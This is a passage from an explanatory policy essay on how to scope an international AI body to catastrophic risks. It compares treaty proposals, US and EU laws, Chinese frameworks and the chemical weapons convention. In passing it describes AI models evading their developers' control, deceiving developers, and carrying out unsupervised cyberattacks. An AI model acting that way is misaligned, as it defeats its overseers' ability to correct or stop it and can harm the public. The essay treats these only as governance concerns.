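# Drafting a catastrophic-risk-only mandate for an international AI body and keeping it narrow

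## What a catastrophic-risk-only mandate is and who wants one

A catastrophic-risk-only mandate would confine an international body for artificial intelligence (AI) to a short list of very large dangers that cross borders, usually led by weapons uplift and loss of control. Weapons uplift is help from an AI system that makes someone materially more able to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Loss of control means AI systems acting outside human direction in ways that people cannot reliably correct or stop. National governments or other organisations would handle all other concerns about AI, including privacy, bias, jobs and what chatbots may say about political leaders. No group of states has founded such a body. Scholars and foundations have proposed it, and their proposals compete with plans, some already signed, for organisations that deal with AI as a whole.

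A mandate is the set of purposes and powers that members give an international body, usually in its founding treaty. It has a subject, which is what the body deals with, and functions, which are what the body does about it, such as setting standards, inspecting, collecting reports and giving aid. Scope expansion is the growth of a body's work beyond what its founders agreed. Suppose six states along a river set up a commission whose subject is floods and whose function is measuring them. The members later pass a resolution asking it to issue flood warnings too, which adds a function. Then one rich member pays for a pollution laboratory, which adds a subject. A few years later, the commission's lawyers advise that it can't study floods without studying droughts. The commission now makes water policy for a whole region, although its members have never amended the treaty.

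Washington and Beijing disagree about scope before any drafting starts, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security. China (2025) calls on states to give equal weight to development and *anquan* in the Chinese text of its Global AI Governance Initiative, which it sent to a UN commission on science and technology. An engineer could read that as a call for systems that do not fail, and a police ministry could read it as a call for systems that do not endanger the state. Chinese policy includes both readings and counts harmful content and social disorder among the risks of AI. A body for "AI *anquan*" could therefore acquire content goals (aims about what people or AI systems may say, show or spread) and stability goals (aims about public order or the protection of a government's authority) without anyone feeling that its subject had changed. US policy rejects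 international control of AI in general. President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, the US broadcaster VOA reported after his November 2026 meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

### The case for a narrow body

The most complete recent plan is *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva. Stauffacher argues that current efforts are weak because they try to govern "AI" as one thing, when national systems conflict at only a few points. He models his plan on bank regulation after the 2008 crisis, when governments agreed on shared standards, such as extra capital and tighter supervision, for banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system, and each kept its own rules for the rest.

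He would sort AI in the same way, into three layers. The first, a binding core, would cover loss of control and the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm, and would apply only to systems above a threshold of computing power and demonstrated capability. The second would be voluntary technical cooperation between states and developers on common evaluation methods, common formats for incident reports, and standards for documenting models. The third would leave everything else to national governments, including deployment rules, data policy, industrial strategy and, explicitly, content governance.

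The argument for rivals is that each country gives up little of its own path by agreeing to avoid outcomes that would wreck every country's. Stauffacher adds that duties based on what a system can do fall equally on American, Chinese, European and open models, and he thinks this neutrality makes them negotiable. Under such a plan, China would keep its content rules at home and the US would not have to help enforce them. Stauffacher also warns that the threshold must stay tied to the listed risks so that it does not become "a vehicle for broader regulatory ambitions".

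His list is looser than that warning suggests. "Military harm" could cover a very large share of military uses of AI, well beyond weapons of mass destruction. He would also have the threshold reviewed periodically by the UN's scientific panel on AI, whose own subject is broad.

Stauffacher thinks that most states will refuse a binding regime on extreme risks unless they get access to the technology in return, because otherwise the countries that have it will seem to be denying it to everyone else. He points to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states accepted restrictions in return for a promise of shared peaceful technology, and notes that much of the Global South regards that promise as poorly kept. For AI, he wants help in adapting open models to local languages, regional pools of computing power, and public funding for open models. Development banks and multilateral funds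 would do most of this work, so the core body could formally stay small. But he wants states to negotiate risk duties and access together, and a state that accepts the duties in exchange for access will judge the body on both.

A Hungarian proposal, Bayer's (2026) *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, reaches a similar mandate in a different way. It proposes an organisation (IAIGO) whose sole purpose would be to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. The European Union would launch it, and states, companies, researchers and civil society would run it together. Bayer calls privacy, bias and market regulation important but leaves them out because she sees no prospect of global agreement on them. She also warns the EU, which has exported its privacy law with some success, against writing privacy or content rules into the founding charter.

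IAIGO would enforce its rules through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let customers' software use a model on a company's servers. The organisation would keep a register of APIs for high-risk models. An operator that broke the rules would lose its place on the register or its access keys, and no state would have to coerce another. Bayer concedes that users could get round this with unregistered APIs or closed systems. This gap is large because, as Stauffacher observes, China releases several of its leading models with open weights, which anyone with enough hardware can run without an API.

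Whether a narrow mandate would last depends more on two details of Bayer's plan than on its enforcement. First, Bayer expects that IAIGO could "over time" add auxiliary branches for ethics, human rights and data governance. A government that joined because the charter left those subjects out would have reason to think the omission is temporary. Second, Bayer describes the register as an extension of the contract terms by which AI companies already forbid certain uses of their models, including disinformation. If IAIGO adopted those terms unchanged, it would be enforcing a content rule from its first day, even though its charter never mentions content.

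Both authors claim that rivals can agree on a mandate to address catastrophic risk and probably on little more. Neither claims that catastrophe is the only harm worth an international response.

### The case for a broad body

The opposing view starts with who would take part. Chesterman and Hall (2026), who had both served on the UN's advisory body on AI, wrote *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* in response to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had called for a "simple framework" for advanced AI under a US-led forum. They welcome a simple framework but write that "simple cannot mean selective". They want an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, and their case for it, only part of which concerns catastrophe, rests on four problems: the speed of the technology, the fragmentation of national rules, the companies' lack of outside accountability, and unequal shares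 of computing power, data and talent.

Chesterman and Hall propose modest functions for the agency. It would maintain a body of evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments build regulatory capacity and host exchanges about frontier risks, but it would not license every model. Much of that list matches Stauffacher's voluntary layer, so the two camps disagree mostly about which subjects the body should cover. A narrow body could do nearly everything on Chesterman and Hall's list and still refuse a government's request for help with job losses.

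Much of the case for a broad mandate rests on harms that people already suffer. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) records the growing circulation of AI-generated child sexual abuse material and sexual deepfakes, and links chatbots that flatter users' beliefs to severe mental health incidents, some of them fatal. A body limited to catastrophic risks would not help the victims. Mia Mottley, prime minister of Barbados, raised a small state's concerns at a summit in November. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, she said that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have an off switch for the systems it buys. A hacked bank could be ruinous for one island and still fall below any threshold that the large powers would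 accept as catastrophic.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made the same point as a principle when he told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that "every nation needs a seat at the table," according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*. At that conference, Xi presented China's new AI organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South. InfoCom, a Greek outlet, reported in *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) that he also offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars. A government with few engineers and little computing power benefits more this year from a training place than from a seat on a committee about runaway AI.

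The two camps disagree most about whether to wait for the great powers. Chesterman and Hall would start with a coalition of willing middle powers and would not let the US or China hold up the process. That is reasonable for a body that spreads skills and evidence, but it works less well for catastrophic risk. According to estimates cited by the United Nations panel, the US has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, and companies in those two countries develop almost all leading general-purpose models. A coalition without the US and China could test the models these companies release, but it could not bind the companies. A body limited to catastrophic risk therefore needs both countries, while a broader one can start without them, which helps explain why only the broad kind has a signed treaty.

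### What exists in December 2026

That treaty created the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its seat in Shanghai. Twenty-nine states, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed it on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that ten of the founders are African and twelve are Asian. Eight more states, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

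By late November the number had reached 38, according to *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* on the Russian site Клерк.ру. The article gives 26 November as the date the agreement entered into force, but also as the date of the Russian government's decree of acceptance. Under the decree, the foreign ministry was to notify China that Russia had accepted, according to Татар-информ's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ*, so the date may well apply only to Russia. It is therefore uncertain whether WAICO legally exists yet.

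Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the agreement article by article. Article 2 sets out four purposes: making human-centred AI available to all, widening cooperation in a non-discriminatory environment, closing the gap in access, and jointly addressing "AI risks, challenges and impacts". Article 3 confines WAICO to civilian AI and lists its functions, which are to match supply and demand among members, build capacity, coordinate strategies, governance rules and technical standards, encourage open-source work, support the UN process and cooperate with other organisations. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) ranks capacity building first among WAICO's priorities.

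WAICO is broad in both subject and function. Risk is one of its four purposes, the agreement does not specify which risks, and the word "impacts" is open enough to cover content and public order without an amendment. The one firm limit, to civilian AI, is a poor fit for a catastrophic-risk mandate because it excludes all military systems and almost nothing else.

The organisation's rules also make growth easy. Members decide by consensus if they can and otherwise by two-thirds of those present and voting, so even if all 29 founders were members, fewer than half of them could carry a decision. The Council may create subsidiary bodies and accept money from other governments, companies and individuals. Such gifts must not alter the organisation's purposes, as Magliveras notes, but few would because the purposes are so wide.

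The General Assembly set up two UN bodies on AI under Resolution 79/325 of August 2025. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity and assess evidence without prescribing policy. That function is narrow, but the panel's subject is about as wide as AI itself. The United Nations report of July 2026 covers topics from security and the economy to human rights, democracy, culture and child safety. It includes loss of control and malicious use by novices, as well as the concern that persuasive AI content weakens "public trust, social cohesion and democratic deliberation". The panel means this as a finding about democracy, but a government with stability goals could quote the words "social cohesion" with approval.

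The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all UN members can discuss AI, held its first session in Geneva in July 2026. According to Berliner Zeitung, Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in a debate on AI. The Dialogue covers a broad range of AI topics but can only discuss them. Magliveras sees no way for either UN body's work to lead to binding rules, and no discussion of a treaty.

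In November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* quotes Guterres asking states there to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight. By the end of the day he had softened the request, asking states to "begin discussions" on a framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had already said the framework would be a structure within which countries could build their own safety arrangements, not a treaty or a regulation, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

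The Bridgetown agenda was wider than the word "risk" in the call suggests. It included a roundtable on access, inclusion and linguistic diversity, though it left out military uses, and Guterres sought about three billion dollars for a capacity fund. The call's proposals for independent tests of advanced models and cross-border reports of serious incidents would still suit a narrow body well. The Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. The closest thing to government support for a narrow subject may be an appeal by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models. Head Topics reports that 32 states and the European Commission have signed it.

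The talks between the US and China come closest to the short list of shared dangers, though they have produced no organisation. An earlier attempt, in Geneva in 2024, went badly. It followed a 2023 visit to California during which Xi had shown interest in an emergency channel. Four people who attended the Geneva meeting told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated American concern about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, told the paper that Beijing tends to see any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". Chinese participants might well reply that access to chips was the security question that mattered to them. In November 2024 the two governments nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, a much smaller subject than the one they had failed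 to agree on in Geneva.

The Los Angeles Times traces the revival of US–China talks in May 2026 to shared alarm over Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic with powerful hacking abilities. In September Trump and Xi agreed on a Super Intelligence Dialogue ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI) and on a channel for reporting incidents. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks could deal with uncontrollable autonomous agents and with the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. These topics are nearly the same as loss of control and weapons uplift, with the addition of cyberattack. According to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), in remarks on 10 November he spoke of testing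 models before release, preserving human control and opening a direct line for serious incidents, but did not say whether the line was working. Bessent later said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting contains the agreement.

China's position has changed since Geneva on at least one point. In July Xi himself called for AI to stay under human control, a concern his officials had dismissed two years earlier. In the same speech, InfoCom reports, he objected to stretching the idea of national security in AI, which in context is a complaint about export controls. The September agreement also came in a package with tariffs, investment and rare earths, so either side could tie the dialogue to trade again. The incident channel is narrow, but the White House described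 the dialogue itself as covering the "risks and benefits" of AI, which leaves room for chips and market access.

Even the United States and China have not yet agreed which incidents their AI communication channel should cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an autonomous agent breaking into websites in either country would likely trigger a notice. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that broke into a server without damaging anything would fit Triolo's description but not Chan's. The White House announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

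## Choosing and defining the risks the body may act on

Triolo and Chan gave different answers about the incident channel because Triolo looked at how an incident came about and Chan looked at how much harm it did. A treaty on catastrophic risk needs both tests, because either one alone lets in too much. Triolo's test would admit an AI agent that escapes human direction by ignoring an order to stop and buying office chairs, while Chan's would admit a stock market crash that ruins millions of people even when no AI system has done anything dangerous.

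A scope definition can use four elements: the route to harm, the size of the harm, its cross-border effect and the class of AI system covered. Three legal texts already use most of them. SB 53 is California's 2025 law on developers of the most advanced models. New York's RAISE Act, amended in 2026, follows it closely. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and companies can sign it to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. The table compares these texts with Stauffacher's plan for ICT4Peace. The "operations" in its last row are the individual calculations used to train a model.

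| Element | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU Code | ICT4Peace plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to harm | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime by a model; a model evading control | Help with the same weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; any others the provider identifies | Loss of control; misuse for biological, cyber or military harm |
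| Size of harm | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident | Significant impact on the EU market; no figure | Potentially catastrophic; no figure |
| Cross-border effect | None required | Able to spread at scale through products built on the model | Inherently transboundary |
| Class of system | General-purpose models above 10^26 operations | The most advanced general-purpose models, with a presumption above 10^25 operations | Models above a line between 10^26 and 10^27 operations, with capability well beyond the prior state of the art |

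### Route and size in two American laws

SB 53, as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces it, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to harm above the limits in the table. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

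The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amends the RAISE Act, repeats California's definition. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the act once legislators had accepted a rewrite based on the California law, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the amending bill on 27 March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026). Both laws also provide that a fall in the value of shares does not count as damage to property. Without that rule, a minor incident at a listed company might reach the billion-dollar threshold just because the company's share price fell.

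The figure of 50 people came out of negotiation. An earlier version of SB 53 required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly. Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025) also gives 100 as the number in New York's first version. Both states halved the number of people but kept the billion dollars. Governments drafting a treaty might well want a much higher casualty figure, since a factory accident can injure more than 50 people without becoming an international matter.

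The exact death threshold matters less than it appears to, because officials must apply the definition before anyone is hurt, and nobody can forecast whether a model will contribute to 40 deaths or to 60. A model that gives expert help with a pathogen would meet a threshold of 50 deaths or 5,000. The exact figure matters more for theft and extortion, where losses vary widely. A fixed dollar amount also favours rich countries, where property costs more, and losses from the bank hack that worried Mottley could fall below it. Measuring losses against national income would be fairer to small states, but it would bring many more incidents within the body's reach.

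The words "single incident" narrow the definition considerably by excluding harm that accumulates across many users, such as the deaths that the UN panel links to chatbots. The two laws also exclude information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere. That rule would be useful in a treaty because it would stop the body from acting on information already available in textbooks or through search engines. A third exclusion, for lawful activity of the federal government, would be much harder to copy, because a treaty would have to extend it to every member government, and each could make its own activity lawful.

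The definition must require both a listed route to harm and a minimum size of harm. A chatbot that praises a banned party against its developer's instructions has, read literally, evaded its developer's control. SB 53 doesn't cover this case only because the praise doesn't kill 50 people or cause a billion dollars in property damage. If a treaty joined the two requirements with "or", a government seeking stability could use the loss-of-control entry against political speech.

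### The cross-border test

Neither state needed a cross-border requirement, so treaty drafters would have little to copy. If the treaty covered only harm that occurs in at least two countries, it would exclude most chemical attacks, since a nerve agent released in one city usually stays there. Covering any harm that could occur in two countries would exclude almost nothing, because people can use the same model anywhere.

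Under the EU's version, the test is whether harm can spread along the "value chain", the companies that build products on a model. That suits a common market, but in a treaty it would cover bias and false content as well as weapons, because a flaw in a popular model reaches every product built on it. Drafters would do better to apply the cross-border test once, when they choose which routes to list, rather than to every incident afterwards.

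### How the EU's list shrank to four

The AI Act defines systemic risk broadly, as risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and has a significant impact because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. For the Code, independent experts appointed by the European Commission had to turn this definition into a list that companies could work with.

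The first draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice named six risks, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*: offensive cyber capabilities, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reduced these to five by folding automated research into loss of human oversight. It put privacy, child sexual abuse material, infrastructure failures and many other risks into a second tier that companies only had to consider. The third draft took discrimination off the compulsory list, as Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* describes. That left weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, which the final Code kept.

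The second draft's chairs said they favoured risks that develop fast, cascade, are hard to reverse or let a few people do great damage. They also asked whether major international reports already recognised the risk and whether a company could assess it in its own model. Treaty drafters could adopt that last criterion, because an international body can't supervise a risk nobody knows how to test for.

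Discrimination lost its place among the compulsory risks because of the phrase "high-impact capabilities". *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group CDT, explains that the drafters had begun requiring a compulsory risk to result directly from whatever makes the most advanced models more capable than others. CDT replied that the scale at which people use a model matters as much as its novel abilities. It also cited research in which larger models understood African American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. If that finding holds generally, some discrimination grows with capability, and the drafters' test can't by itself separate weapons risks from bias.

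Some of the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act objected more strongly. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the responsible commissioner, they called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow an agreed law through a code of practice. Civil society groups protested in *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) that protections against child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images had become voluntary. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, made the opposite complaint in its *EU AI Act*, that even the shorter list would shut out small developers and researchers.

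Harmful manipulation probably survived because the drafters could connect it to capability. The second draft describes it as specific to high-impact capabilities such as autonomy and persuasion, but attributes discrimination to "model propensities", which are tendencies that a weak model can also have. The final entry covers the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. That concern is reasonable for a union of democracies with courts that protect speech, but an international body with the same entry would have to decide when persuasion distorts beliefs, and its members would disagree whenever the beliefs concerned a government.

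The four listed risks are also only a minimum. The final text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a provider to search for others. The provider starts from the five broad areas of harm in the AI Act, with examples that include public mental health, the environment, economic security, concentration of power and "false content", and takes account of incidents, near misses and relevant information from the EU's AI Office. A risk counts as systemic if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, significant for the EU market and able to spread at scale. The provider must analyse any such risk and decide whether it is acceptable before releasing the model. A company that signed up to four risks may therefore have to assess false content as well.

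### What the Chinese lists add

Two Chinese documents from 2025 show how far agreement might extend. One is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, official guidance from China's national cybersecurity standards committee on almost every kind of AI risk. It lists loss of human control, cyberattacks and AI help with weapons alongside harmful content and damage to social order. The framework is good evidence of what Chinese officials worry about, but it doesn't show that they would accept a body limited to the worst of these risks.

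Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for developers. It concentrates on severe risks and proposes limits that models should not cross in four areas: cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. These areas are close to the EU's four, although the framework's weapons category, biological threats, is narrower.

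Weapons uplift, loss of control and cyberattack appear on all of the lists, and biological weapons are the only kind of weapon that every list names. However, the lists differ in what they include under these shared headings. For loss of control, SB 53 counts only a model that evades its developer or user, while the EU entry covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A developer cannot shut down an open model that someone has downloaded, even if the model faithfully obeys its user, so a Chinese laboratory that releases such models would want to know whether it had caused a loss of control. A treaty should define loss of control as a situation in which no responsible person can correct or stop the system, which would exclude an obedient open model.

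Manipulation is on the European list and both Chinese lists but not in the American laws. European and Chinese officials could probably agree on the word quickly, but the Europeans would be thinking of elections and the Chinese of rumours that weaken public order. Each side would expect the body to act on that side's meaning, so their agreement would be a poor reason to include manipulation. A narrow mandate should leave it out, even though large-scale deception by AI may do serious harm.

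### Compute thresholds

Drafters use training compute, the total number of operations needed to train a model, to define which systems a rule covers. The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. SB 53 and the RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26 and include later fine-tuning in the total. Stauffacher proposes a threshold between 10^26 and 10^27. Developers can estimate training compute before training begins, which helps them plan, whereas they can't test for dangerous skills until they have a model.

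As computing gets cheaper, a fixed computing threshold starts to cover ordinary developers. The Code's chairs assumed that its heaviest duties would apply to between 5 and 15 companies, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10^25 operations within a few years. As training gets more efficient, a dangerous model can also stay below the threshold. Suppose that developers halve the computing needed for a given skill each year. A skill that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^25 after three years, an eighth of the American threshold. Raising the threshold would cover fewer ordinary developers but miss more of these efficient models.

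The American totals also leave out the computing that a finished model uses while it works on a task. A model that stays below the threshold in training may become much more capable when its operator gives it more time and hardware for each answer. Under the EU Code, providers should consider those resources when they assess risk, but the AI Act's presumption depends only on the computing used in training.

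Stauffacher recognizes that fixed compute thresholds weaken, and he would require demonstrated capability as well as compute. Requiring both would exclude an efficient model with dangerous capabilities because it had used too little compute. He also measures capability against the prior state of the art, so the tenth model able to help design a pathogen might be excluded because nine others could already do it. The AI Act has a similar weakness, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and a biological weapon is no less deadly when better models appear. A treaty could instead use compute to decide which models must be tested, and cover any model that shows a listed dangerous capability, whatever its size.

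SB 53 also leaves out specialised systems, because it covers only models that developers train on broad data and design for general use. It doesn't cover a smaller tool built to design proteins, even if that tool would help a weapons-maker more than a chatbot could. Including such tools would fit a narrow mandate, because the listed route would still exclude nearly everything else biologists do with them.

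Thresholds need regular revision, and the two states handle this differently. From 2027, California's technology department will recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. Under the law, it should prefer definitions that outsiders can verify, which would matter even more between rival countries. Its assignment does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk. From 2028, New York's new AI office may recommend changes to any part of that state's law. California's arrangement is better for a treaty because experts can keep the technical thresholds up to date without getting a regular chance to propose new subjects for the mandate.

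### A closed list or an open formula

A closed list lets the body act only on the risks it names, while an open formula adds words such as "other comparable risks". There is a serious argument for open wording. Few people writing a treaty in 2016 would have thought to include an AI agent that deceives its developer, and amending a treaty can take years. It would look absurd for the body to recognise a new danger of the same magnitude and have no power to act on it.

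The word "comparable" does not specify what members should compare. Mass unemployment may be comparable to a cyberattack in cost, and a wave of false news in speed and reach. Weapons, runaway agents and cyberattacks have little in common besides being dangerous, so it would be hard for lawyers to narrow the term by arguing that general words at the end of a list cover only things of the same kind. In the EU, providers look for additional risks under the supervision of one regulator and one court. An international body would probably decide by majority which risks were comparable, and a state could be bound by decisions on a subject that it had refused to accept when it joined.

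Vague wording can also shrink a mandate. The dispute over the EU Code began because legislators wrote a broad definition and left experts to decide which risks it covered, and the experts read it more narrowly than the legislators had intended. If a treaty referred only to "catastrophic AI risks" and left a technical committee to list them, the committee would decide much of what the body may act on. States would then have reason to pack the committee with experts who shared their view of how broad the mandate should be.

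The list of routes should therefore be closed and written into the treaty itself. Members could let the body's experts report on an unlisted danger without giving the body power to set rules, inspect or spend money on it. This would somewhat delay action when a new danger appeared. Drafters would also have to word each entry carefully. The EU Code, for example, defines "including" as introducing a non-exhaustive set, so even its four specified risks are open-ended.

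### Whether cyberattack belongs on the list

The case for including cyberattacks is strong. They are on all of the lists, and alarm over Mythos's hacking abilities helped revive the talks between Washington and Beijing. But of the risks on every list, cyberattacks are the most likely to draw the body into work unrelated to catastrophic risk.

Espionage is part of the difficulty. A spy and a saboteur break into a computer in much the same way, by finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it. Once inside, the spy copies files, while the saboteur destroys them. Defenders look for the same flaws to repair them. The EU's entry on cyber offence mentions automated vulnerability discovery and exploit generation, so an international inspector applying it would test for skills that intelligence agencies prize. Neither the US nor China is likely to show a rival how well its best models perform. Both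 would want an exemption for lawful government activity like the one in SB 53, and such an exemption would release some of the most capable attackers from the rules.

Information control is harder to see in a draft. SB 53 and the RAISE Act use the word "cyberattack" without defining it. American courts can look to other statutes and earlier cases for a definition, but rival governments share no such sources. If an AI agent helped people in China get around the national internet filter, a Chinese official could call it an attack on a protected network, while an American official could call it access to information. If the treaty referred to threats to *anquan* (which means both "safety" and "security") in cyberspace, the Chinese reading would be at least as natural as the American one.

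A treaty could narrow the entry by following California's SB 53, which counts a cyberattack only when a model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. The EU Code also covers a model that helps a human attacker. California's wording covers the unsupervised agents that both governments say they fear and excludes most espionage. The treaty could narrow the entry further by requiring that an attack cause deaths, large-scale physical damage or the prolonged failure of an essential service such as power, water or hospital care. It could also state that copying, publishing or gaining access to information is never enough to qualify. The agent that gets around the internet filter would then fall outside the treaty, whatever either government called it.

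This wording has drawbacks. It would exclude criminals who use a model as a skilled assistant, and it would probably exclude Mottley's bank. A government could also assign a token supervisor to an autonomous system and claim that a human was in charge, so the treaty would have to define oversight as the practical ability to understand and stop the attack. If negotiators can't agree on an entry this narrow, they would do better to leave cyberattack off the list and discuss it through the US–China incident channel. A vague term would do less harm there because the channel only carries messages and has no power to inspect.

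## Keeping a definition narrow as technology changes: the chemical weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the same problem that a narrow AI treaty would have. It must address one danger while the technology changes, and nearly every dangerous material also has peaceful uses. Governments signed the treaty in Paris in 1993, and it took effect in 1997. It created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which is based in The Hague and has 193 members. The OPCW's subject has barely changed since 1997, but its functions have grown, and the largest addition divided its members.

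### The general purpose criterion

Article II of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* defines chemical weapons broadly and then exempts permitted uses, a rule known as the general purpose criterion. A toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals. Toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them count as chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose. The exemption applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A list of forbidden poisons alone would fail because chemists could invent a poison that was not on it, and because it would either ban or ignore chemicals that industry uses every day.

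The treaty permits four kinds of purpose:

- peaceful work, such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that don't depend on a chemical's toxicity
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

A town waterworks' tank of chlorine is not a weapon, because its purpose is peaceful and the amount fits that purpose. The same gas is a weapon if an army fills barrels with it to drop on a village. A laboratory that holds three tonnes of nerve agent "for medical research" fails the treaty's test because the amount is too large for that purpose, and nobody has to prove what its director intended. Inspectors can measure a quantity, but if the test were intention alone, they would have only an accusation and a denial.

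The criterion is open-ended, but it has not spread to other subjects because it covers only toxic chemicals. It excludes bullets and explosives, since they don't kill by chemical action on life processes. It also excludes a factory that poisons a river by accident, because the factory's purpose was industrial. The criterion leaves the means open but fixes the subject, while a phrase like "other comparable risks" in an AI treaty would leave the subject itself open.

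### The schedules and how members change them

The treaty also lists some chemicals in three schedules, and a chemical's schedule determines what a government must declare and what inspectors may check. Schedule 1 is for chemicals such as sarin and mustard gas, which have been weapons or could easily become weapons and have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry doesn't make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 is for those that industry may make in such quantities, including phosgene and hydrogen cyanide. According to an introductory note, the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Chlorine, for example, is on none of them, but using it as a weapon is still illegal.

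Members can change the treaty in two ways. One is to amend its articles, including the definitions in Article II. This requires a special conference, which a third of the members must support. At the conference, a majority of all members must vote for the amendment and none against it, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it.

Administrative or technical changes to the annexes, which include the schedules, follow an easier route. A state sends a proposal to the Director-General, who assesses it within 60 days. The 41-member Executive Council recommends acceptance or rejection within 90 days of receiving the proposal. If no state objects in the following 90 days, the recommendation stands. If one does, the question goes to the Conference of the States Parties, where every member has a vote. The Conference decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of those voting.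 An approved change normally takes effect 180 days later, so even an unopposed proposal can take about a year.

The same two-thirds majority also decides whether a change is technical, which seems to let it bypass the first route. The drafters excluded the most sensitive annex rules, those on short-notice "challenge" inspections, from the easier procedure, but a two-thirds majority could still rewrite the criteria for listing a chemical. The damage would be limited, because a bad listing would subject more chemicals to inspection but would not change what counts as a weapon.

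### The Novichok update

The first change to the schedules followed the attempted murder of Sergei Skripal, a Russian former double agent, in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. The weapon was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. No schedule included it. Chemistry World points out that the attack still broke the treaty, because the general purpose criterion doesn't depend on the schedules.

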